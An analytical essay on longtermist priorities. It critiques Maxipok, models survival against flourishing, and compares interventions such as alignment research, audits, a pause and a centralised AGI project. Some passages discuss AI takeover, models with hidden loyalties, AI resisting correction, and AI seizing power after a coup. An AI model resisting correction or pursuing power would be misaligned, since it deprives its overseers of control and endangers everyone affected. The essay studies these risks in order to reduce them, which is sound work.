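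The philosopher Andreas Mogensen raised a more moderate version of the worry with MacAskill in the discussion that Tremlett hosted. He argued that extinction lasts forever, while the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions seem likely to fade unless something locks them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, through institutions that AI enforces or territory in space that its owners can always defend. He put the chance of reaching a point of no return for all intelligent life from Earth at perhaps 1 to 5 per cent. Mogensen's gut feeling was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he said he had not thought about it much.

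Present events can affect the long-run future even if lock-in doesn't come immediately. A dictator might seize power with the means to keep it for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and then acquire AI that makes the regime permanent. A democracy that survives the next 30 years might handle the arrival of that AI differently.

A permanent effect can still be unpredictable. Someone who helps write a treaty on space may affect what happens for millions of years without knowing whether the change will be good. A decision's permanence is a reason to work on it only if people can also make a good outcome more likely. This is easier for some decisions than others, since the harm a cruel dictator would do is much easier to foresee than a treaty's effects on distant galaxies.

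The effects of preventing extinction may also fail to last. They would extend over millions of years only if later generations were much safer. As Mogensen points out, the case for preventing extinction therefore depends heavily on the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10 per cent every century, a civilisation that survived this century would last only ten more on average.

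### Whether most lock-ins are already existential catastrophes

Critics of the case against Maxipok do better to defend it as a rule of thumb than to defend Dichotomy in its strict form. Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, argues that a rule of thumb cannot be false and that people should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. He doubts that he would have accepted MacAskill and Assadi's precise version even when he broadly agreed with Maxipok. He also argues that showing a better action exists is not enough to replace the rule, because people need practical guidance on how to find that action.

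Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. Most lock-ins that would predictably lead away from the best outcomes in the long term may leave the world less than 10 per cent as good as it would have been without any such lock-in. They would then count as existential catastrophes, so anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. Cotton-Barratt allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

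This reply applies to many middle outcomes. If value has no ceiling, a permanent dictator or an AI that wasted the distant galaxies would cause an existential catastrophe, even if people lived comfortably on Earth. People who follow Maxipok would therefore already try to prevent it.

But Cotton-Barratt compares the outcome with how good the world would otherwise have been, which may be much less good than the best feasible future. Suppose a dictatorship locks in a future worth 0.02. If a free society would have reached 0.6, the dictatorship leaves only about 3 per cent of that value and clearly counts as a catastrophe. If a free society would have reached only 0.08, within MacAskill's range, the dictatorship leaves 25 per cent. Under Greaves's definition, losing the other three-quarters would be a catastrophe if the threshold were 50 per cent, but not if it were 90 per cent.

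The weaker form of Dichotomy is therefore most plausible to people who expect free societies to do very well in the end, through convergence or trade. People who expect free societies to fall far short of that should count fewer lock-ins as catastrophes, and they have more reason to look for improvements that Maxipok leaves out.

Some of those improvements would make catastrophes less bad. Under Cotton-Barratt's threshold, a future that keeps 9 per cent of its value and one that keeps nothing are both catastrophes, so Maxipok gives no reason to prefer the first.

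## How a two-outcome framing changes priorities

People who sort futures into successes and failures can score any project by how much it raises the chance of success. This score is inaccurate when a project also changes how good the successes or failures are, and the error can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two projects.

### Two ways for an action to do good

*Beyond Existential Risk* divides an action's value into the gain from making existential catastrophe less likely and the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi measure both gains against a baseline in which someone wastes the same time or money. Let Pb be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline, Kb the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it, and Px and Kx the same quantities if someone takes action x. They call (Px − Pb) × Kb the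 action's existential impact and Px × (Kx − Kb) its trajectory impact, and the two add up to its overall impact. Anyone who scores actions only by the chance of avoiding catastrophe leaves out the trajectory impact.

They illustrate the danger with an imagined choice. Small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and the world's governments are deciding whether to form a strong world government. Forming one would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time.

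Suppose a surviving future is worth 1 without the world government (Kb) and 0.95 with it (Kx), and the world government raises the probability of survival from 0.99 (Pb) to 1 (Px). Its existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so its overall impact is −0.04. Someone following Maxipok would still support it, because a 5 per cent loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

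The answer depends on how long the loss lasts. If the world government had a 20 per cent chance of being permanent and would otherwise soon dissolve without lasting harm, the expected loss would be 0.01, which would cancel the gain. If the chance were lower, forming it would be the better choice. The calculation counts only the long-run value of the future. In a world of eight billion people, a 1 per cent risk of extinction means 80 million deaths in expectation, and someone who gives special weight to people alive now might accept the world government to save them.

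### How the dividing line changes a ranking

Suppose a foundation wants to fund one of two projects and expects the following futures. All the figures are invented.

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution to expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent rule by a small group | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| Muddled but open: people make serious mistakes and can still correct them | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
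| Flourishing | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.355 |

Project X moves two percentage points of probability from extinction to rule by a small group, perhaps by building shelters that a dictator would end up controlling. Project Y moves two points from rule by a small group to the muddled but open future, perhaps by making coups harder. X adds 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004, to expected value. Y adds 0.02 × (0.5 − 0.2), or 0.006, so it is the better project.

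The foundation would reach other answers if it sorted the five outcomes into two groups.

| How the foundation scores the projects | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Each outcome has its own value | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Only survival counts, at its average value | 0.008 | 0 |
| Extinction, small-group rule and gradual disempowerment are all failures worth 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

Futures in which people survive have an average value of 0.355 / 0.85, or 0.418. If the foundation counts only survival, it credits X with an existential impact of 0.02 × 0.418, or about +0.008, and Y with nothing, because Y does not reduce the risk of extinction. This leaves out trajectory impact, which is about −0.004 for X because X adds dictatorships to the surviving futures and so lowers their average value.

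Counting all three bad outcomes as failures leads the foundation to choose Y, but it counts Y's benefit as twice its actual size and X's as zero. If X moved four points instead of two, it would add 0.008 and be better than Y, but it would still score zero.

Neither way of grouping the outcomes counts the benefit of making a bad outcome less bad. Suppose another project would raise the value of gradual disempowerment from 0.1 to 0.2 without making it less likely, for instance by guaranteeing everyone an income. It would add 0.015, more than X and Y together, but a foundation that looked only at the chance of success would have no reason to fund it.

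Counting only survival can still give the right answer. If X prevented extinction without affecting anything else, as a defence against asteroids might, the two percentage points of probability it saved would be spread over all the futures in which humanity survives, in proportion to their probabilities. X would then add 0.008 and be better than Y. X is better whenever the futures it makes possible have an average value above 0.3, so the foundation needs to know what would happen if X prevented extinction.

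MacAskill and Assadi suggest looking for "grand challenges", events where decisions could raise or lower the future's expected value by 0.1 per cent or more. X and Y would both easily meet this standard, since they raise the total of 0.355 by about 1.1 and 1.7 per cent. If the foundation used this standard, it would not ignore either project, but it would still have to compare them.

People also disagree about where the line between survival and extinction falls. In *Discussion Thread*, part of a week-long online debate, participants voted on whether it was better to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to increase the value of futures where "we" survive. The organisers defined "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. One voter ignored the definition because, under it, an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as extinction if the AI survived. Another followed it and treated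 most work on AI risk as improving futures where "we" survive. So two people whose top priority was preventing an AI takeover could vote on opposite sides.

An organiser suggested counting an AI takeover as survival if the AI was conscious or morally valuable, and as extinction otherwise. A participant replied that people who disagreed about morality might then never agree on what counts as extinction. MacAskill avoids this problem by describing AI safety as being about who guides the future, because he expects AI systems to spread through space in essentially every world where they disempower humanity.

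### Surviving and Flourishing

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), by MacAskill and Phil Trammell, uses a simpler model with two quantities. Surviving, or S, is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe this century. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The expected value of the future is then roughly

S × F.

MacAskill and Trammell leave the chance of surviving later centuries out of the model. They assume that nothing people do now changes this chance, so including it would multiply the value of every option by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. They also treat the value of the future after a catastrophe as zero.

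That simplification requires a strict definition of catastrophe. A future counts as a catastrophe only if, by 2100, something has essentially guaranteed that its value will be within 0.001 of zero, where a best feasible future is worth 1. Many middle outcomes therefore count as survival. A coup that left the future worth 0.02 would lower F, while an AI takeover that created nothing of value would lower S. MacAskill and Trammell concede that this can be unintuitive. They considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found that distinction very blurry.

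Suppose S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, so expected value is 0.08. Raising S by one percentage point gives 0.81 × 0.1, a gain of 0.001. Raising F by one point gives 0.8 × 0.11, a gain of 0.008, eight times as much. Raising F from 0.1 to 0.125 would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe this century.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in the two shortfalls, 1 − S and 1 − F. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1 per cent raises S from 0.8 to 0.802 and adds 0.0002. Cutting the shortfall in F by 1 per cent raises F from 0.1 to 0.109 and adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. In general, a point of F is worth S / F times as much as a point of S, and the ratio for equal proportional cuts is

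S × (1 − F) / (F × (1 − S)).

| S | F | Value of a point of F relative to a point of S | Gain from cutting 1 − S by 1% | Gain from cutting 1 − F by 1% | Ratio of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

Forethought's own table gives the two gains in the last row as 0.0001 and 0.9801. These are the gains from removing each shortfall completely, but the table's ratio is correct.

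The larger ratios come partly from the choice of measure. When S is 0.8 and F is 0.1, cutting each shortfall by 1 per cent raises S by 0.2 percentage points and F by 0.9 percentage points. The 36-fold difference is relevant to a funder only if those two increases are about equally hard to achieve.

The estimate of F also matters a lot. MacAskill and Trammell rely on the argument that even free and prosperous societies would probably miss most of what is possible. Someone who thinks value has a ceiling, and that a common-sense utopia is close to it, might put F at 0.8. If S were also 0.8, a one-point gain in either would be worth the same. In the foundation's example, S is 0.85 and F is 0.418, so a one-point gain in F is worth about twice as much as a one-point gain in S. Reducing F's shortfall from 1 by a given proportion is worth about 8 times as much as reducing S's shortfall by the same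 proportion.

MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, concedes that the argument fails for people who think catastrophe very likely. Seth Herd objects in reply that the chance of survival is far below its maximum, because nobody who examines the problem of aligning superhuman AI in detail can justify a risk estimate below 10 per cent. Another commenter replies that people who reject the arguments for doom have less reason to publicise their views, so the most visible experts may be unusually pessimistic.

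For someone who accepts a low value for F, this dispute matters less than it might seem, because both ratios favour F whenever S is larger than F. If S were only 0.5 and F were 0.1, a point of F would be worth five times as much as a point of S, and the result would reverse only if the risk of catastrophe exceeded 90 per cent. The dispute matters more to someone who expects survivors to do well. If S were 0.3 and F were 0.6, a point of S would be worth twice as much as a point of F.

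### How much attention each problem gets

A large problem may still be a poor priority if many people are already working on it or nobody knows how to solve it. MacAskill and Trammell guess that the shortfall in F is about 100 times as large a problem as the risk of catastrophe, and 10 to 100 times as neglected.

They expect the gap in attention to widen, because most people badly want to stay alive and hardly anyone cares as much whether distant galaxies are put to good use. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. At that rate, Americans would pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. Warnings could turn some of the desire to survive into money and political attention.

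MacAskill adds that a high risk of catastrophe would require a major failure of rationality, since AI developers and politicians would be gambling with their own lives. Rohin Shah replies that such a failure would not be surprising, because people often neglect their own interests when protecting them requires foresight. Another commenter points out that most developers could behave sensibly and still be unable to stop one overconfident leader. If so, people might do too little to survive even though they very much want to, and work on survival would remain more neglected than MacAskill and Trammell expect.

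The essay also estimates that work on F is 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the same effort solves less of the problem. MacAskill and Trammell think this roughly cancels the difference in neglectedness, but the ranges are wide. If work on F is 10 times as neglected and 100 times less tractable, a 100-fold advantage in scale shrinks to a tenfold advantage overall. With S at 0.65 and F at 0.5, the advantage in scale is only 1.9-fold, and the same assumptions would make work on survival about five times as good. Their conclusion that the two kinds of work are at least roughly comparable in priority is easier to defend than any exact ratio.

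### What kind of world a rescue saves

People are most likely to prevent a catastrophe in a world where catastrophes are likely, and such a world may have other serious problems. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19 per cent and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2 per cent, while in the badly run world they are 1 per cent and 38 per cent. F therefore averages 10 per cent and the risk averages 20 per cent.

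Suppose people learn that they have just prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. The chance that they live in the badly run world is now

0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95.

The expected value of F falls to 0.95 × 1 per cent + 0.05 × 19 per cent = 1.9 per cent, so the future they saved is worth about a fifth of the original average. If the badly run world were likely to contain enough suffering, its future could even have negative value, and preventing its end would then do harm in the long run.

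The example assumes that a safety project prevents the same share of catastrophes in both worlds, which may be wrong for a project that depends on competent government. If an international safety agreement could work only in the well-run world, every catastrophe it prevented would save a future with an F of 19 per cent. A vaccine stockpile that worked anywhere would mostly save badly run worlds.

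MacAskill and Trammell also give an argument for the opposite adjustment. If efficient software could get far more out of a given amount of computing power than people now expect, AI might become dangerous faster. The best possible future would also be better, because every computer could create more value, so preventing an AI takeover would save an unusually valuable future. They find this argument weaker but accept that this is debatable.

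The future may also still have value after human extinction. If humans died out and other species survived, MacAskill and Trammell think it more likely than not that one of them would eventually develop a civilisation. If the chance of this were 60 per cent, and the new civilisation would do as well as a human one, a pandemic that killed only humans would reduce the future's expected value by 40 per cent. An AI that took over and spread through space would probably leave no room for a successor. Someone concerned only with the long run would therefore have a reason to shift effort from preventing pandemics to preventing AI takeover, although both could cause human extinction.

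### Two outcomes for people alive today

A model with two outcomes can also make people more willing to take risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine could keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. When the chance of failure is x, launching raises life expectancy if

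(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 per cent.

Including a middle outcome can change whether a launch seems worthwhile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a launch has a 40 per cent chance of killing everyone, a 30 per cent chance of giving people 1,400 good years and a 30 per cent chance of giving them 1,400 years of servitude. If a year of servitude is worth a tenth of a good year, launching is worth 462 good years in expectation, far more than the 40 people would have without it. If a year of servitude is bad enough to cancel out a good year, the expected total is zero, and people would be better off without the launch.

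For people who care only about the length and quality of their own lives, the risk of a dull or mildly oppressive future is little reason for caution, but the risk of a future worse than death can be a decisive one. Bostrom's model allows life after the launch of advanced AI to be better or worse than life now, but gives it only positive values, so it leaves out futures worse than death.

Bostrom also considers how long people should wait for AI to become safer. Unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow, the best delay is usually less than ten years, because people keep dying of other causes in the meantime. The best delay could be longer if waiting also made servitude less likely, or shorter if waiting gave a small group time to take control of the technology.

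### The case for keeping two outcomes

Despite these errors, people might make better decisions with a crude rule than with a detailed calculation. As Cotton-Barratt argues, a rule of thumb has to be compared with the other rules people could follow. In the foundation's example, Y is better than X if permanent rule by a small group is worth 0.2, equally good if it is worth 0.25, and worse if it is worth 0.3. Nobody can estimate that value so precisely, so a foundation using all five outcomes could easily choose the wrong project while believing it had been careful.

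A two-outcome rule may also be easier for rivals to agree on. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. The commenter worries that abandoning Maxipok would push people towards drastic acts in which one group settles the future for everyone else.

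Some voters in the online debate made similar arguments. One expected a far broader coalition for preventing extinction than for making the future large and wonderful. Another was uncomfortable shaping the future beyond making sure there is one, because visions that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. People with very different moral views can support preventing extinction, but several voters who wanted above all to reduce suffering thought survival might make things worse.

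But the rule with this broad support covers only extinction. Maxipok also covers permanent dictatorships and other futures, and people would have to agree on which ones count as existential catastrophes. A campaign against extinction would do nothing for project Y. Some middle outcomes also face strong opposition even without a two-outcome rule. MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge that many people already want to stop the United States from becoming authoritarian, or an authoritarian country from winning the race to advanced AI.

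Preventing extinction may also be more practical. One voter agreed that moving from 98 to 99 per cent of possible value is as good as moving from 0 to 1 per cent, but preferred to work on extinction because so few other effects seem likely to last. A country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research by itself, whereas settling the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space would probably require regulation, perhaps in many countries at once. People might also resist changes that went against their interests, such as giving AI systems legal protection.

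It can also be hard to tell which changes would make the future better. Ben West, another commenter on MacAskill's post, cites MacAskill's example of giving digital minds legal rights, which could protect those minds from abuse but could also quickly disempower the humans they outnumbered. MacAskill accepts that any particular attempt to raise F may turn out badly. Even so, such an attempt aims directly at a better future, while preventing extinction does good only if the future it saves is worth having.

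MacAskill and Trammell say that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability. They reply that problems differ less in tractability than in size. Suppose each doubling of resources solves 10 per cent of a typical problem. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling would solve only 1 per cent, so solving 10 per cent would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources. They think few problems that seem at all tractable are much less tractable than that. The reply is weaker for problems where nobody can tell whether an action helps or harms, since more resources might only produce larger mistakes.

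They have a better argument from their experience with AI safety. They were once very sceptical that anyone could make progress on AI takeover, and few organisations worked on it. Years of research and new organisations proved them wrong.

But building that field took many years, and superintelligence might arrive before work on F produced results. MacAskill and Trammell think the most neglected kinds of work look better if AI with general human-level abilities is at least three years away. Some problems, such as dividing up distant space, might arise only after AI could do most of the research on them, which would make early human work less useful. Others need work early, because a group that seized power could stop anyone from working on them.

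Time pressure is a good reason to use a two-outcome rule for some decisions. Engineers who have hours to contain a dangerous system do not need to estimate the value of every possible future. Health officials choosing between two ways of preventing the same pandemic can also leave F out if both would save the same kind of world. A government dividing its budget between pandemic defences and protection against coups must include F, because the coups it prevents might have killed hardly anyone.

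## Which interventions help across the middle outcomes

A measure that prevents one middle outcome may do nothing about the others, or make one more likely. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar notes that people trying to prevent extreme power concentration often work on interventions that address only one of its possible causes. That may be fine if the causes are about equally important, but nobody knows whether they are.

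Four questions are useful for comparing interventions.

- Breadth: how many of the five middle outcomes would it prevent or make less bad?
- Side effects: would it make any of them worse?
- Timing: does it work only if people adopt it before a lock-in?
- Feasibility: does anyone have both the power and a motive to carry it out?

Timing matters because people could leave some problems for more capable AI to solve later. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that this will not always work, since some problems will arrive before trustworthy superintelligence does and some opportunities will close early. For instance, countries may find it easier to agree to share power before any of them knows which will come out ahead.

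The entries below compare the main proposals on breadth and side effects. They are judgements based on how each measure would work, because nobody has measured these effects.

| Intervention | AI takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Small-group rule | Degraded knowledge | Recoverable catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Helps | Unclear | Harms | Helps | Helps |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Helps | Little effect | Unclear | Little effect | Little effect |
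| Rules on AI use, with shared access | Helps | Little effect | Helps | Little effect | Unclear |
| Keeping citizens needed | Helps | Helps | Unclear | Helps | Helps |
| AI tools for better judgement | Unclear | Helps | Helps | Unclear | Helps |
| Delay and expiry clauses | Little effect | Unclear | Unclear | Helps | Helps |
| Resilience and recovery | Helps | Helps | Unclear | Helps | Helps |
| Slowing or pausing AI | Helps | Helps | Unclear | Helps | Helps |

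Six of the eight measures have a harmful or unclear effect on small-group rule, mainly because safeguards often give power to whoever runs them.

### Alignment research and audits

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes three main approaches to AI safety. Developers can give an AI good values, make it willing to accept correction, or use monitoring and other controls to stop it from doing harm even if it tries. All three make a takeover less likely. Good values could also make a takeover less bad, since the AI might treat people better and make better use of distant space. If humans stayed in charge, an AI adviser with good values might challenge a selfish leader.

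These approaches can conflict, because an AI that acts on its own moral judgement may resist correction. MacAskill would like AI to be uncertain about morality and to reason well about it. An AI that reasons well can correct its own mistakes, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them. But he doubts companies will build AI that reasons this way, because they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial.

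Research that makes AI obedient without giving it good values makes rule by a small group easier, because a coup leader could rely on such AI. Alignment could reduce gradual disempowerment if aligned systems warned people that they were losing influence, as Davidson hopes, but it could also increase it, because people would delegate more to systems they trusted. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent gradual disempowerment.

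Audits look for loyalties that someone has hidden in a model. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says they would be very helpful against a secretly loyal army but not against gradual disempowerment. Audits could also weaken companies as a check on government. A well-meaning company might build in a way to disable its systems if a government used them to seize power, and an audit could lead to that safeguard being removed. Government oversight of AI companies has a similar drawback, since it makes a coup by a company less likely but abuse by the government easier.

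Companies can start auditing now, and they need to start before compromised systems help train their successors. It is harder to find auditors who answer to neither the company nor the head of government.

### Rules on the use of AI, with shared access

Many of these proposals come from the coup paper by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. AI systems would have to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and strong security would limit even senior executives' access to the systems. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government would oversee it. Developers would have to disclose enough for outsiders to spot emerging risks.

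Having several suppliers does not always make an army safer. Suppose each of three suppliers independently has a 10 per cent chance of supplying systems with a hidden loyalty. The chance that all three do is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent. Using three suppliers therefore helps if the loyal systems would resist the disloyal ones, and hurts if a small disloyal force is enough for a coup.

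Preventing coups may also help prevent AI takeover, since the AI systems that plotters relied on might keep power for themselves. A commenter on Forethought's coup paper adds that plotters could not easily use people to supervise those systems, because most people would oppose the plot.

How sharing access to AI affects the risk of recoverable catastrophes depends on how widely governments and companies share it. Giving the strongest models to courts, legislatures and outside inspectors gives few potential terrorists access, whereas releasing the same models to everyone might give access to many.

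Presidents and chief executives would have to accept limits on their own power, and they may accept them more readily before they have any use for that power. Fear of a coup could also produce bad policy. Another commenter on Forethought's paper imagines leaders citing coup prevention to install their allies as supervisors of AI companies or to speed up the race with China. 80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans could backfire and advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly.

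### Keeping citizens needed

Kulveit and colleagues propose several ways to preserve people's influence. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue to support people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. Researchers could build AI delegates that represent individual citizens. Statisticians could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. A growing number of laws too complex for people to understand would also be a warning sign.

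Keeping people in important jobs helps against several of the middle outcomes. Soldiers and officials can refuse illegal orders, engineers can notice a system misbehaving, and workers who still practise their skills can help rebuild after a disaster. Public payments to people without jobs have an unclear effect on small-group rule, because officials could control recipients by threatening to withhold their monthly income. Shares in AI companies that citizens owned outright would be harder to take away.

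These measures must be adopted early, while citizens can still strike and withhold taxes. They are also expensive. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it. A country that adopted strict limits on its own might fall behind others that did not. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

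### AI tools for better judgement

AI could help people check facts, forecast events, weigh policies and negotiate. MacAskill suggests building such tools sooner and helping governments adopt them, since privacy concerns and purchasing rules may leave officials with worse advice than everyone else. An independent agency could also rate AI models on how well they improve their users' beliefs and decisions. The agency could test whether a model makes accurate claims, can detect its own fabrications, and avoids statements that are true but misleading.

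Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if she had to pick one area of work on concentrated power, it would be tools that help people understand what is happening and coordinate. That understanding lets people respond to a coup, to growing economic dominance or to gradual disempowerment. The same tools could help plotters coordinate, but she also suggests they could let the majority organise faster than ever before. The benefit to the public depends on its having tools about as good as the plotters'.

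The tools are meant to improve collective knowledge, but they might not, because people who all relied on one tool would share its errors. Several competing tools would be safer. The effect on the risk of AI takeover depends on whether the AI advisers are aligned, because widespread reliance on misaligned advisers would give those systems influence over important decisions. MacAskill thinks society is more likely to fail by relying on AI advice too little than too much.

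Companies, universities and foundations can build these tools without new laws, so this proposal is the easiest to start. Getting institutions to use what researchers already know is harder. MacAskill notes that most democracies let voters name only one candidate, although decades of research favour other methods, such as letting voters approve as many candidates as they like. Changing the method would change who holds power, so those who won under the current method have a reason to keep it.

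### Delay and expiry clauses

People could postpone decisions they do not yet know how to make, or make them only for a fixed period. MacAskill recommends this for the rights of digital minds and the ownership of space. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought them into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

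A fixed number of years may be a poor way to set when a law expires. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast as it does today, 20 years would bring 200 years of change at today's pace. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after AI systems have done a certain amount of computing.

Decisions about space could affect who holds power on Earth. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured even a small part of the rest could outgrow all others without fighting them. A treaty could require international agreement before anyone could own anything beyond the solar system. Other limits could take effect only once the space economy reached, say, 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little opposition today, because hardly anyone expects it to matter soon.

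Expiry clauses suit laws that grant power or property better than laws that protect rights, because their effect depends on what happens when nobody renews the law. A clause that returns emergency powers to parliament after a year limits a ruler, but one that ends a ban on AI military commanders after 20 years gives a ruler the chance to install them, especially if citizens have lost influence in the meantime. A misaligned AI that had taken over would ignore both kinds of law.

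### Resilience and recovery

MacAskill worries that a disaster that doesn't kill everyone might make culture less trusting and less open-minded, and might destroy democracies, which he thinks are more common today than history would lead one to expect. Stockpiles, independent power supplies and pandemic defences would reduce the harm whatever caused the disaster. Written records and people trained to run essential services by hand would also make it easier to switch off AI systems, which helps against gradual disempowerment. Some of these defences could save lives during an AI takeover, but they might not stop it.

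The effect of resilience on small-group rule depends on who controls the supplies. A government that owned all the food stores and working generators could demand obedience in exchange for access, while local stores would be harder to use this way. Resilience is relatively feasible because a city or country can build it without its rivals' consent.

### Slowing or pausing development

Slower progress would give people more time for many different decisions. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would have lasted 31 hours if events had moved ten times as fast. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier course.

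Governments could require safety tests for any AI used to develop AI, or agree to limit how many chips and power stations they build each year. Inspectors can count power stations, but a country might cheat by improving its algorithms, which is much harder to detect.

MacAskill hopes rivals would keep such an agreement because they would face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose slowing down together is worth 3 a year to each country and racing is worth 1. A country that cheats gets 5 for one year, and then both race. Let d be the chance each year that the rivalry continues for another. The expected total is 3/(1 − d) from keeping the agreement and 5 + d/(1 − d) from cheating, so keeping it is better when d is above one half. If one year of cheating would probably decide the contest for good, d is low and the agreement fails. Agreements to slow down are therefore easiest to keep before AI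 progress becomes so fast that a single year could be decisive.

The benefits in the table depend on rivals slowing down too. If one careful developer pauses alone, a careless one could take the lead. Enforcing a pause also risks rule by a small group, because an authority able to stop everyone else's AI development could continue its own.

### One central project or many developers

Governments could have a single project develop AGI (AI that can do nearly all the work people can) or leave it to several competing companies. A single project might make an AI takeover or the theft of dangerous models less likely, but it would give a few people enormous power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines this choice for the United States and its allies.

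The best case for centralising AI development is that a single Western project would have no Western rivals to race, so it could spend longer on safety. Pooling computer chips might also increase its lead over China, giving it time to pause when AI became most dangerous. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, concedes that dispersed development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

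A single project would also have fewer security systems to defend. If five companies each had a 5 per cent chance per year of having a model stolen, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 23 per cent. One project would be safer if its chance of theft were lower than that. But Hadshar and Davidson warn that a single project would attract earlier and more serious attacks.

MacAskill argues that putting one group in charge could make a good future more likely. Suppose a good future depends on getting five decisions right. If five separate groups make one decision each, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about 8 per cent. If a single group makes all five, and is equally likely to get them all right or all wrong, that chance rises to 50 per cent, even though the group is less likely to be right on each decision. MacAskill does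 not think this is enough reason to concentrate power, because people are bad at judging who is responsible enough to hold it and may conclude that they themselves are.

The strongest argument for dispersing development is that competition limits power without relying on promises. Rival companies have the expertise to expose one another's hidden loyalties and a commercial reason to do so. They also have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives everyone else access to advanced AI. A single project could promise outside checks and wide access, but might abandon both once it was powerful enough. Centralising might not slow the race either, since China could merge its own projects in response and try harder to steal Western models.

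Hadshar and Davidson find the overall effect very unclear but lean against centralising because of the risk of concentrated power. A small change in the estimates could reverse that judgement. Suppose a free future is worth 0.5, small-group rule 0.2 and AI takeover 0.05. If centralising replaces three percentage points of takeover risk with free futures, it adds 0.0135 to expected value. If it also turns five percentage points of free futures into small-group rule, that shift subtracts 0.015, so dispersal is slightly better. If centralising removed four points of takeover risk instead of three, the gain would be 0.018 and centralising would be better.

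### Designs between the two

Regulated competition would keep several companies but make them all meet the same safety and security standards. Governments could help the companies protect their models from theft. This preserves independent centres of power, but regulators would have to be strong enough to restrain the companies without coming under one leader's control.

Another possibility is to centralise only the largest training runs. One project would train the underlying models, and many companies would adapt them and compete to sell the results. Banning the project from lobbying and from selling directly to the public would limit its influence. However, the companies would depend on the project for their models, and it might keep the best ones for itself.

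In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill favours a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat. Its nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and other countries that cooperated would receive part of the profits.

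The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or which constraints to place on its values, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founding members. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need its partners to pass one. The arrangement would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner.

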